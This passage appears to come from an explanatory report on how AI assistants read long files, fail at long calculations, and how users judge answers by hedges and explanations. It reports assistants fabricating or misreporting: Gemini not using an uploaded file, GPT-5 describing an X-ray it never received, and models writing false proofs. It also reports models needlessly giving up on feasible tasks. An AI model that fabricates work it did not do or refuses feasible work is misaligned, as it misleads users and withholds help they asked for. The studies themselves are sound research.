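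OpenAI says this approach can work poorly for summarising very large documents or comparing several large files. The company recommends asking about one document at a time, breaking up very long ones, and combining the summaries afterwards. That would work for the termination clauses only if each summary recorded whether the clause was there.

OpenAI warns that these details may change, and some probably have. In mid-2026 the guide still gave 128,000 tokens as the largest window, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* listed 196,000 for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

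ChatGPT's upload limit gives ordinary users little idea of how much the model can read. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* sets a maximum of 2 million tokens for a text document, but doesn't state how much of it the model reads. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* gave free users of the faster model a window of 27,000 tokens, about 1.4% of that maximum. (The 16,000 mentioned earlier for the same model is from another OpenAI page.) A window of 27,000 tokens could hold about 40 pages of 500 words, but OpenAI put the usable input at about 12 pages, because instructions, memories, reasoning and the reply share the space.

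Current figures for paying users are harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the newer models but doesn't give window sizes. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* reports that OpenAI's price tables in September listed 54,000 tokens for fast answers on the Plus plan and 256,000 for answers with reasoning. It also reports that ChatGPT gives no warning as the window fills. AI Toolbox has an interest in that claim, because it sells a ChatGPT add-on that includes a window meter.

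Claude has a larger context window on paid plans. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens in ordinary chats for the newest models, 500,000 for several older ones and 200,000 for the rest. The 600-page file may not fit in a 500,000-token window, because it would take about 540,000 tokens on the Claude model that fits only 555,000 words into a million tokens.

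A Claude project is a workspace with its own stored files. When those files approach the limit of the window, the software switches to retrieval. Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects* (2026) says this lets a project hold up to ten times as much. Of the three companies, Anthropic describes the clearest notice to users. An indicator shows that retrieval is on, and users can see Claude calling a search tool.

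Anthropic also says that retrieval doesn't reduce the quality of the answers, but it gives no data. The claim is plausible for questions like the one about clause 14, but hard to believe for the count of contracts, because retrieval loads only part of the material. Anthropic itself says that projects keep everything in the window when possible "for optimal performance".

Page count also limits what Claude can analyse in a PDF. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* says that Claude can analyse both text and images in PDFs of under 100 pages, but only text in those of over 1,000. It doesn't give a rule for lengths in between, such as our 600-page file. Any contracts that are scanned images with no text layer may be unreadable to Claude if it analyses only text in a file of this length.

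Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* lists an on-screen warning, "Your uploads may be too large for the best results", and explains that the reply may then miss details or connections, especially when a prompt depends on many details scattered through large files. The count of contracts is such a prompt. But the warning doesn't identify which pages the model missed, and Google doesn't explain whether Gemini cuts off the excess or searches it.

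Gemini's context window also depends on the plan. In May 2026, Google listed 32,000 tokens without a subscription, 128,000 on the Plus plan and one million on Pro and Ultra. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* reports complaints that Gemini loses track of long chats well before reaching these limits. One user estimated that it could process a huge file with the first prompt but then retained only about 16,000 tokens of the conversation. Nobody has confirmed this, and Google had not responded when the article came out.

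The table shows how much of the 400,000-token file each allowance could hold if nothing else took up room.

| Product | Allowance in tokens | Largest possible share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, fast model (June 2026) | 27,000 | 7% |
| ChatGPT Plus, fast model (September 2026) | 54,000 | 14% |
| ChatGPT Plus, with reasoning (September 2026) | 256,000 | 64% |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, text from uploads (mid-2026) | 110,000 | 28% |
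| Claude, paid plans, newest models | 1,000,000 | All |
| Claude, paid plans, models with the smallest window | 200,000 | 50% |
| Gemini without a subscription (May 2026) | 32,000 | 8% |
| Gemini Pro and Ultra plans (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | All |

### Text that arrived but was used badly

A larger context window fits more of a document, but a model can overlook something even when the whole document fits. In 2023, researchers found that the models of the time often missed facts in the middle of a long input, a weakness that became known as "lost in the middle".

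Even a model that reads every page equally well will find counting harder than looking something up, because small errors accumulate. Suppose all 180 contracts are in the window, and the model judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it makes no mistake at all is

p^180

If p is 99%, this comes to about 16%, and the model will misjudge nearly two contracts on average. If p is 99.9%, it rises to about 84%. The total can still be right if the model wrongly includes one contract and wrongly leaves out another, but then the list behind it is wrong. A user who tested the 99% model on single contracts would find it right 99 times in 100, and might reasonably trust it with the count.

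A model that gives a total covering contracts it hasn't seen has made up at least part of it, whereas miscounting contracts it has read is an ordinary mistake. A larger context window or a shorter file helps when the model can't see all the text. If it miscounted contracts it had read, it would do better to go through them one by one and give its verdict on each, which also lets the user check a few.

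A correct answer about a late page doesn't prove that the assistant had that page when it did the count, because retrieval may fetch the page for the test question and not for the count.

### The 518 institutions

*AI Awareness for File-Based Work* (Miryala, 2026), published on the software developer website DZone, describes a real case in which a user of the paid version of Gemini Pro uploaded a CSV file with records for 518 institutions. The most important figure for the task was the total number of full-time equivalents (a count of staff or students that adds part-timers together), 3,672,638.

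Gemini's first replies were polished but generic. They did not give the total or the number of rows, or explain how the conclusions followed from the file. The user repeatedly asked for a careful review and told Gemini to stop using an earlier response format, but it carried on in the same way. Gemini later wrote that it had not incorporated the file "effectively" earlier and had been "rigidly stuck" in the original format.

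Length is an unlikely explanation. Even at 100 tokens a row, 518 rows would come to about 52,000 tokens, well within the context windows Google listed for its paid plans a few months later. Miryala does not settle on a cause. The system may never have opened the file, may have opened the wrong one, or may have summarised the contents without adding anything up.

Gemini's explanation doesn't settle the matter. A model has no log of what it did with a file unless the software supplies one, and an apology is the natural reply to a user who has complained several times. Miryala advises disregarding apologies unless the next response contains new evidence.

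The article also quotes only two passages from the transcript, so readers can't check the exact wording of the request or whether the total appeared later. It doesn't identify the version of Gemini. One transcript can show that this kind of failure happened but not how often it happens, and Miryala doesn't claim otherwise. The most useful detail is that the user found the problem because they already knew the file well enough to notice that its main figure was missing. A colleague who received only the finished text might have accepted it.

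### When a program reads the table

An assistant can use code to analyze a table that is too long for its context window, because only the program's output has to fit. Miryala includes a program of a few lines that loads the CSV file, prints the number of rows and the column names, and adds up one column, so the model doesn't have to read the 518 records.

This is why OpenAI can exempt spreadsheets from the 2-million-token limit and cap them at about 50 megabytes instead. At four characters per token, a spreadsheet of that size saved as plain text would be about 12.5 million tokens, more than twelve times the largest window in the table above.

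How much of a file an assistant reads can depend on the file's format. ChatGPT Enterprise sends spreadsheets to Python, but treats a table in a JSON file (a plain-text data format) as ordinary text unless the user asks for code. It could therefore count every record in a spreadsheet but read only some of the same records in a JSON file. Claude accepts Excel files only when code execution is switched on.

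The program can still count the wrong thing. Miryala's script replaces blank cells with zero before adding, so the total for a file with 50 missing values would not show that any were missing. But the user can see that instruction in the code and change it.

Contracts are harder than tables because the program has to recognise a termination clause. It could search each contract for the word "termination", but it would miss "either party may end this agreement on 30 days' notice", and it might count a contract that mentions termination only to forbid it. A better program would split the file into its 180 contracts, ask the model the same question about each one separately, and add up the answers. Each contract takes up only 2,000 tokens, so it would fit in the window. However, the model would have to read 360,000 tokens over 180 calls, which would take money and time.

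## A calculation too long to carry out

Going through 180 contracts one at a time takes a while, but 360 would take only twice as long. In some tasks, a single extra item doubles the work. The usual example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.

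To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the smaller ones on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves M is therefore

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

The table below assumes that an assistant writes 10 tokens for each move and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a list with no mistakes |
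|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Less than one in a trillion |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | Effectively zero |

The list for 20 disks would fill a context window of one million tokens ten times over. Yet a few lines of Python can print any of these lists:

```
def move(n, start, spare, goal):
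    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

move(15, 1, 2, 3)
```

An assistant that can run code would only have to write a program, which could save all 32,767 moves for 15 disks to a file almost at once. If the user just wants the number of moves for 20 disks, the formula gives it in one line. Whether the task is too long therefore depends on what the user asks for and which tools the assistant has.

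### The argument in *Hallucination Stations*

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that some tasks are beyond any language model working alone. They start from the fact that a model does a fixed amount of work to produce each token. For an input of N tokens, this is roughly

N² × d operations

where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. On their computer, a small Llama model carried out 109,243,372,873 operations for any input of 17 tokens. It made no difference whether the input asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to a quadratic equation.

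They reason that if a task needs more operations than this, the model can't carry it out, and any right answer is an accident. They count such accidents, like the lucky 47 for the sales file, as hallucinations too. Their theorem covers tasks whose number of steps grows at least as fast as n³, where n is the size of the problem and smaller than N. They conclude that a model given such a task "will unavoidably hallucinate". A second model can't reliably check the first one's answer either, because it has the same limit and checking can take as much work as solving.

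The weak point is that the limit applies to each token and not to the whole reply. A model that writes out its intermediate steps gets a fresh round of computation for every token, so

total work ≈ work per token × number of tokens written

Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes little thought, so a model can in principle solve a puzzle of any size if it can write enough tokens without a mistake. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape their argument, because the computation per token is still limited in the same way and the token budget for reasoning is far too small for many tasks. They describe this as intuition and leave a rigorous analysis to future work. The limit per token matters little when a task divides into small steps, but they are right about the budget, as the row for 20 disks shows.

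The theorem is also too broad. Multiplying two 10-by-10 matrices the ordinary way takes 1,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the work the Llama model did on 17 tokens. A model may still get the product wrong, but not because it ran out of operations. Sikka and Sikka also say that a model can't work out how many strings of length k can be made from n tokens. Listing them all could take too long, but the number is simply n^k.

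A model given a task that is too long for it can also avoid hallucinating by declining, or by writing and running a program that carries out the steps. Sikka and Sikka accept that larger systems built around language models can do more than one model alone. Their argument is best read as a warning about long calculations that an assistant claims to have done without tools.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

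Sikka and Sikka cite in support an Apple study from June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*. In it, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini increasingly hard versions of four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi. The models had no tools, and the prompt required a complete list of moves, which a program checked one by one.

Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, it began to fall at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at exact computation and that their reasoning did not carry over to larger problems.

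The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him as saying he intended it as "obvious satire". Some of its objections were still sound.

One objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution. A model that gave this correct answer would have scored zero, because the checking program accepted only a list of boat trips. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another published reply, also objects to the unsolvable puzzles.

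Lawsen's other main objection was that models sometimes stopped a long list on purpose. Someone who repeated the Tower of Hanoi test got the reply "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This is a partial decline, and a user who wanted to understand the puzzle might be happy with it. A program that requires every move would mark it as a failure, as it would a list with an illegal move. The quotation comes from someone else's test, so it doesn't show how often this happened in Apple's. Shojaee and colleagues say they analysed only replies in the requested format, which may have excluded some of these shortened replies.

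In a revised version, they dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. At 10 tokens a move, the 12-disk solution is the longest that would fit in the 64,000 tokens they allowed. But they stood by their main finding. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. The models also began to fail the river puzzle at three pairs, which takes only 11 trips.

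Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit, and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. That could explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong move near the start. The critics were right that the scoring could count a correct or reasonable reply as an error, but this probably explains only some of the failures.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a precise figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure reasoning, but a user who just needs the moves will be better off with the program.

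### Why accuracy falls so suddenly

Accuracy can collapse sharply on longer puzzles even when a model is no worse at any single move, so a collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost track of the method. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Apple's puzzles with eight disks, about as many as a model would solve if it made a mistake on 0.7% of its moves. At the same error rate, that model would solve roughly 3% of puzzles with nine disks and 0.1% of those with ten.

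*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its test, models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The prompt supplied the method, and the disks were labelled at random so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the results fitted a formula based on small random errors accumulating.

Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when they removed chance by having it pick the most probable token every time. But a network can misjudge an occasional move even without that randomness. Their stronger evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which a constant error rate wouldn't predict. Both explanations may be partly right.

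### Giving up or getting it wrong

Apple's scores counted wrong attempts together with replies in which the model gave up and claimed that the task was too long for it. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks and used a panel of language models to find the replies in which the model gave up. They call giving up in this way "context anxiety", although they identified it only from what the models wrote.

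| Model | Gave up, as a share of failures | Tried and failed, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 gave up on nearly all the hardest problems. This supports Lawsen's claim that some apparent failures of reasoning were cases where a model declined to do the calculation. The models also declined many problems unnecessarily, since the researchers say every problem fitted well within the models' token limits.

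The table shows that the later Claude model's failures were much harder to notice. A user who reads "this is too long for me to solve completely" knows to look for another method, but a user given a wrong list of 4,095 moves can't easily tell that it's wrong. The table doesn't show how often each model failed, so we can't use it to judge which one was best.

Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task will take. After each attempt, they asked the model how many tokens the solution had needed. Models that had complained about length overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. Because the question came after the attempt, giving up could have caused the high estimates rather than resulted from them. Further training on correct solutions without complaints about length cut those complaints by more than half, so the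 complaints seem to be partly a habit that developers can change.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again dropped abruptly beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%, and some of the wrong answers were confident. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. These results don't show where the limits of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are, because both models came out later.

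With better surrounding software, language models can complete much longer calculations. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around language models that completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. A single model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of doing the same.

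### Answers that are cheap to check

A user who receives a long list of moves can run it through a simple program that looks for illegal ones. Some other problems have answers that are very hard to find but easy to check. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. Finding them by hand could mean trying 23 primes, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 with a calculator. Made-up factors would almost certainly give a different product. For some numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method can find the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but checking them still takes only one multiplication.

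The shortest route through a set of cities is different. A user can add up the distances and confirm that a route is as long as the assistant says, but this doesn't show that no other route is shorter. For n cities, the number of possible round trips is

(n − 1)! / 2

which for 20 cities is about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need nearly two years. Sikka and Sikka use this as an example of an answer that a model can't verify, on the condition that the check uses no shortcuts. There are shortcuts, though. A standard method from the 1960s takes about n² × 2^n steps, or some 400 million for 20 cities, which is a short job for a computer. Each extra city roughly doubles the work, so the method soon becomes impractical too. Specialised software can solve many much larger cases, but no known method is quick in every case.

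An assistant that calls a route "the shortest" without running a suitable program makes a claim that neither it nor the user can easily check. It would do better to call the route the best it has found. The user could still check the length and decide whether the route is good enough.

### False proofs and "no answer" in mathematics

Most mathematical proofs are hard to check as well. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with three OpenAI researchers, Noam Brown recalls that professors disliked how earlier reasoning models would write a very convincing but wrong answer when they couldn't find the right one. The professors had to read closely to find an error such as a reversed inequality.

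The interview was about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote only that the model "did not produce a solution" for problem 6. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said in the interview that the team had used a lot of computing power on the problem, and that the model replied "No answer" rather than making up a solution.

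This is a first-hand account, but it comes from the company that built the model and concerns a single problem. Brown said only that the model admits when it doesn't know "at least more frequently". The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing* includes his story about a sceptic who sends him the same problem after every new release. The latest model still couldn't solve it, but for the first time it recognised that it couldn't. In the Olympiad itself, a worthless proof would have scored zero, the same as "No answer".

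A later contest for AI systems suggests that many still submit something. In the second round of the First Proof project, the organisers gave four systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that expert referees reviewed 39 submissions and that seven of the problems received at least one passing grade. If each system could submit one proof per problem, only one of a possible 40 was missing, and at least 11 submissions were for the three problems that no system passed. A failing grade doesn't always mean a false proof, because the referees also judged novelty, writing and citations. Sorting the good submissions from the bad took a pool of thirty experts.

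### What happened to 66 unsolved problems

Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a test that didn't need referees. They chose 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that lets a computer check every step. The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

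Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. All the other attempts ran out of budget without producing a proof that passed the check.

An attempt could therefore end only with an accepted proof or at one of the limits, not with a false proof or a decline. A model got no credit for reporting early that it was stuck. The scores count only accepted proofs, so they don't show how many false ones the checker rejected.

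The checker must reject a submission if it proves a statement merely resembling the conjecture, changes a definition to make the conjecture trivial, or assumes what it is supposed to prove. It must also reject any submission that contains "sorry", the word Lean uses as a placeholder for a missing step. In an ordinary written proof, a phrase such as "it is easy to see that" can hide the same kind of gap, and the reader has to notice it.

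The drawback of this certainty is that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to put it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines translated a known result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

The test also allows for conjectures that are false. Astra solved three more problems in further attempts, many with larger budgets, and two of its five results were disproofs. Erdős and his co-authors had suspected, for example, that a certain kind of infinite network existed, and Astra proved that it didn't. A user who writes "prove that" usually assumes the statement is true, much as a user who asks about an attached photograph assumes it is attached, and this gives a model less reason to look for a disproof.

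The extra attempts show how much a failure can depend on the budget. Astra disproved problem 1, which Erdős had posed in 1931, once for $405 and again for $1,384, but failed in two other attempts. Two more problems were each solved in only one of three attempts. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on the five solutions, and 172 attempts covering most of the remaining problems produced no solutions.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. At least 15 of the problems that Astra had failed to solve for $300 in the original run were therefore solvable.

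## What people infer from the way an answer is written

A program can check a proof regardless of how persuasive it sounds, but most questions have no such checker, so a user who doesn't know the subject has to judge an answer largely by its wording. Several experiments have measured how well people do this. The best-known ones used models that are now obsolete. Their findings about readers should last longer, though readers may also change as they get used to assistants.

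### Judging an answer by its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. UC Irvine (2025) quotes Mark Steyvers as saying, "There's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

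The 301 participants, all in the United States, judged answers from one of three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, every answer came with the model's ordinary explanation.

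Participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers measured from its token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the letter the model chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

The researchers then sorted the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculated

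calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence in the group − share of the group that was right|

A perfect judge would score zero. The researchers also measured discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: the model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
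| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination: the model | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Discrimination: people, ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities did much better, so the explanations left out useful information in the network. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging answers about it.

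Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers included an unusually large share of questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so someone who expected its usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy on the selected questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

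### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, the models wrote nine versions of each answer, combining three levels of confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the versions with no explanation had about nine.

People were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty and when its explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, which is no real difference. This matters for fabrications because an assistant can write a long explanation as easily for an invented answer as for a real one. GPT-5, for example, wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray it had never received.

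The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants had seen the different wordings regardless of how confident the model was, so the researchers kept only the ratings where wording and confidence matched. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" at 65% confidence or below, "sure" above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. As the table shows, people's judgments improved for all three models.

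These results look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 65% and calibration error averaged 0.20, both still better than with ordinary explanations. But nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but it didn't improve the accuracy of their own answers, because they didn't know enough to replace the doubtful ones with better ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered each question themselves after seeing the model's response. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were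 right 39% of the time.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it give false reasons for doubt. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "velocity" when asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In a shorter version, it began by doubting the right answer and ended by calling a wrong one correct.

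### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory, and let them look things up. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong.

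One group saw the answers without hedges, which are phrases that express doubt. For the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge. The second group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the third saw impersonal ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these were not statistically significant. The group without the AI system got 74.2% right, so even first-person hedges did not make people more accurate than they would have been on their own. The result would probably be different with a system that was right more than half the time.

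Surprisingly, the hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, so that a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The next table, from an exploratory analysis, shows how often participants got the question right.

| Group and wording | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI system, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
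| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A hedge saved some people from a wrong answer and put others off a right one. If q is the share of the system's answers that are right, the effect of adding hedges at random is

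change in accuracy = (1 − q) × gain on wrong answers − q × loss on right answers

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the system was right, so they help overall only if the system is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. If people reacted in the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, randomly placed first-person hedges would lower their accuracy by about 2 points and impersonal ones by about 9. Hedging only the wrong answers would avoid this loss.

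This calculation covers only the effect of a hedge on the answer that contains it. On answers without a hedge, the first-person group was also more accurate than the group that saw no hedges, which suggests that seeing a few hedges made people more careful in general. They were also less willing to use the system, averaging 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25. A developer of an accurate assistant might not want that effect.

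Participants in the first-person group showed some of their caution by checking answers. They said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. This checking may be why their answers improved while those of Steyvers's participants did not. But the AI system greatly reduced searching overall. Participants without it searched for 93% of answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw the system's answers without hedges.

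Hedges also failed to put many people off. When the system gave a wrong answer with a first-person hedge, 48% of participants still submitted that answer, compared with 35% of people who had never seen it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found much stronger effects in a simulated trivia task:

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
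| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. The tasks also differed, and people can agree with a yes/no answer by chance. Still, the medical answers continued with a fluent explanation and links, which may have influenced people more than the opening hedge. That would fit the finding that explanations raise confidence even when the answer expresses uncertainty.

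People also disagree about what a hedge means. Of the 186 participants in the two groups given hedged answers, 102 thought the system couldn't answer the question properly. A few thought it was trying to avoid liability, protect its credibility or seem more human. Someone who reads a hedge as a routine disclaimer has little reason to check that answer.

### Success on a harder task

People also judge an answer by how the assistant has done before. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had responded to a different question and let them revise their estimates. They collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

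For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the first answer could mislead them. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly solved an economics problem about income and saving, which made people more confident that it could solve an arithmetic problem, but it got that one wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question. It correctly identified Hume's view of morality but couldn't identify in which of two scenarios someone had clearly done wrong.

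These expectations would be reasonable if a person had written the answer. Students usually learn arithmetic before economics and use it there, so doing well in economics is good evidence that a student can do arithmetic. A language model doesn't learn from text in that order, and it may have seen many worked examples of one problem and few of another. It can also recall a standard solution without being able to carry out every step reliably.

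The limits in the earlier sections have even less to do with difficulty. An assistant can know the title of Einstein's dissertation and make up the title of Kalai's, although both questions are equally simple. To a user, counting the rows of a sales file looks much easier than disproving a conjecture that had been open since 1931. GPT-6 Astra can disprove the conjecture, but no model can count the rows of a file it never received.

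Vafa and colleagues also show how such expectations can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tests the first model may learn to give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. The same user may conclude that the second model can do all mathematics. If the user then gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable calculus questions, it will get only two-thirds right.

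The evidence that this happens with more capable models is weak. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 came first when wrongly trusting an answer counted the same as wrongly distrusting one, but last when wrongly trusting one counted 99 times as much, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure. However, the scores in the second case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The researchers also used a program to predict people's expectations.

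People seemed to learn more from failures. The same program predicted that they would revise their expectations in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A user who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong can't learn from it in this way, and may count a fabrication as a success.

### Models that attempted more

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports related problems. According to Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, it argues that larger and more extensively trained models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simple ones, and that they tended to give plausible wrong answers where they might have avoided the question.

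In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert says that people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty. The research found no range of difficulty in which users were safe from this, even for easy questions.

The researchers later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal, so the examples don't show how often such failures happened. Those models are now old too, and today's models differ widely in how often they decline, as the results of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's factual test show. It is therefore no longer true that all newer models answer when they should decline. Schellaert's point about people applies whichever model wrote the answer, though a model that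 declines more often gives users fewer wrong answers to miss.

### Explanations, links and marks of doubt

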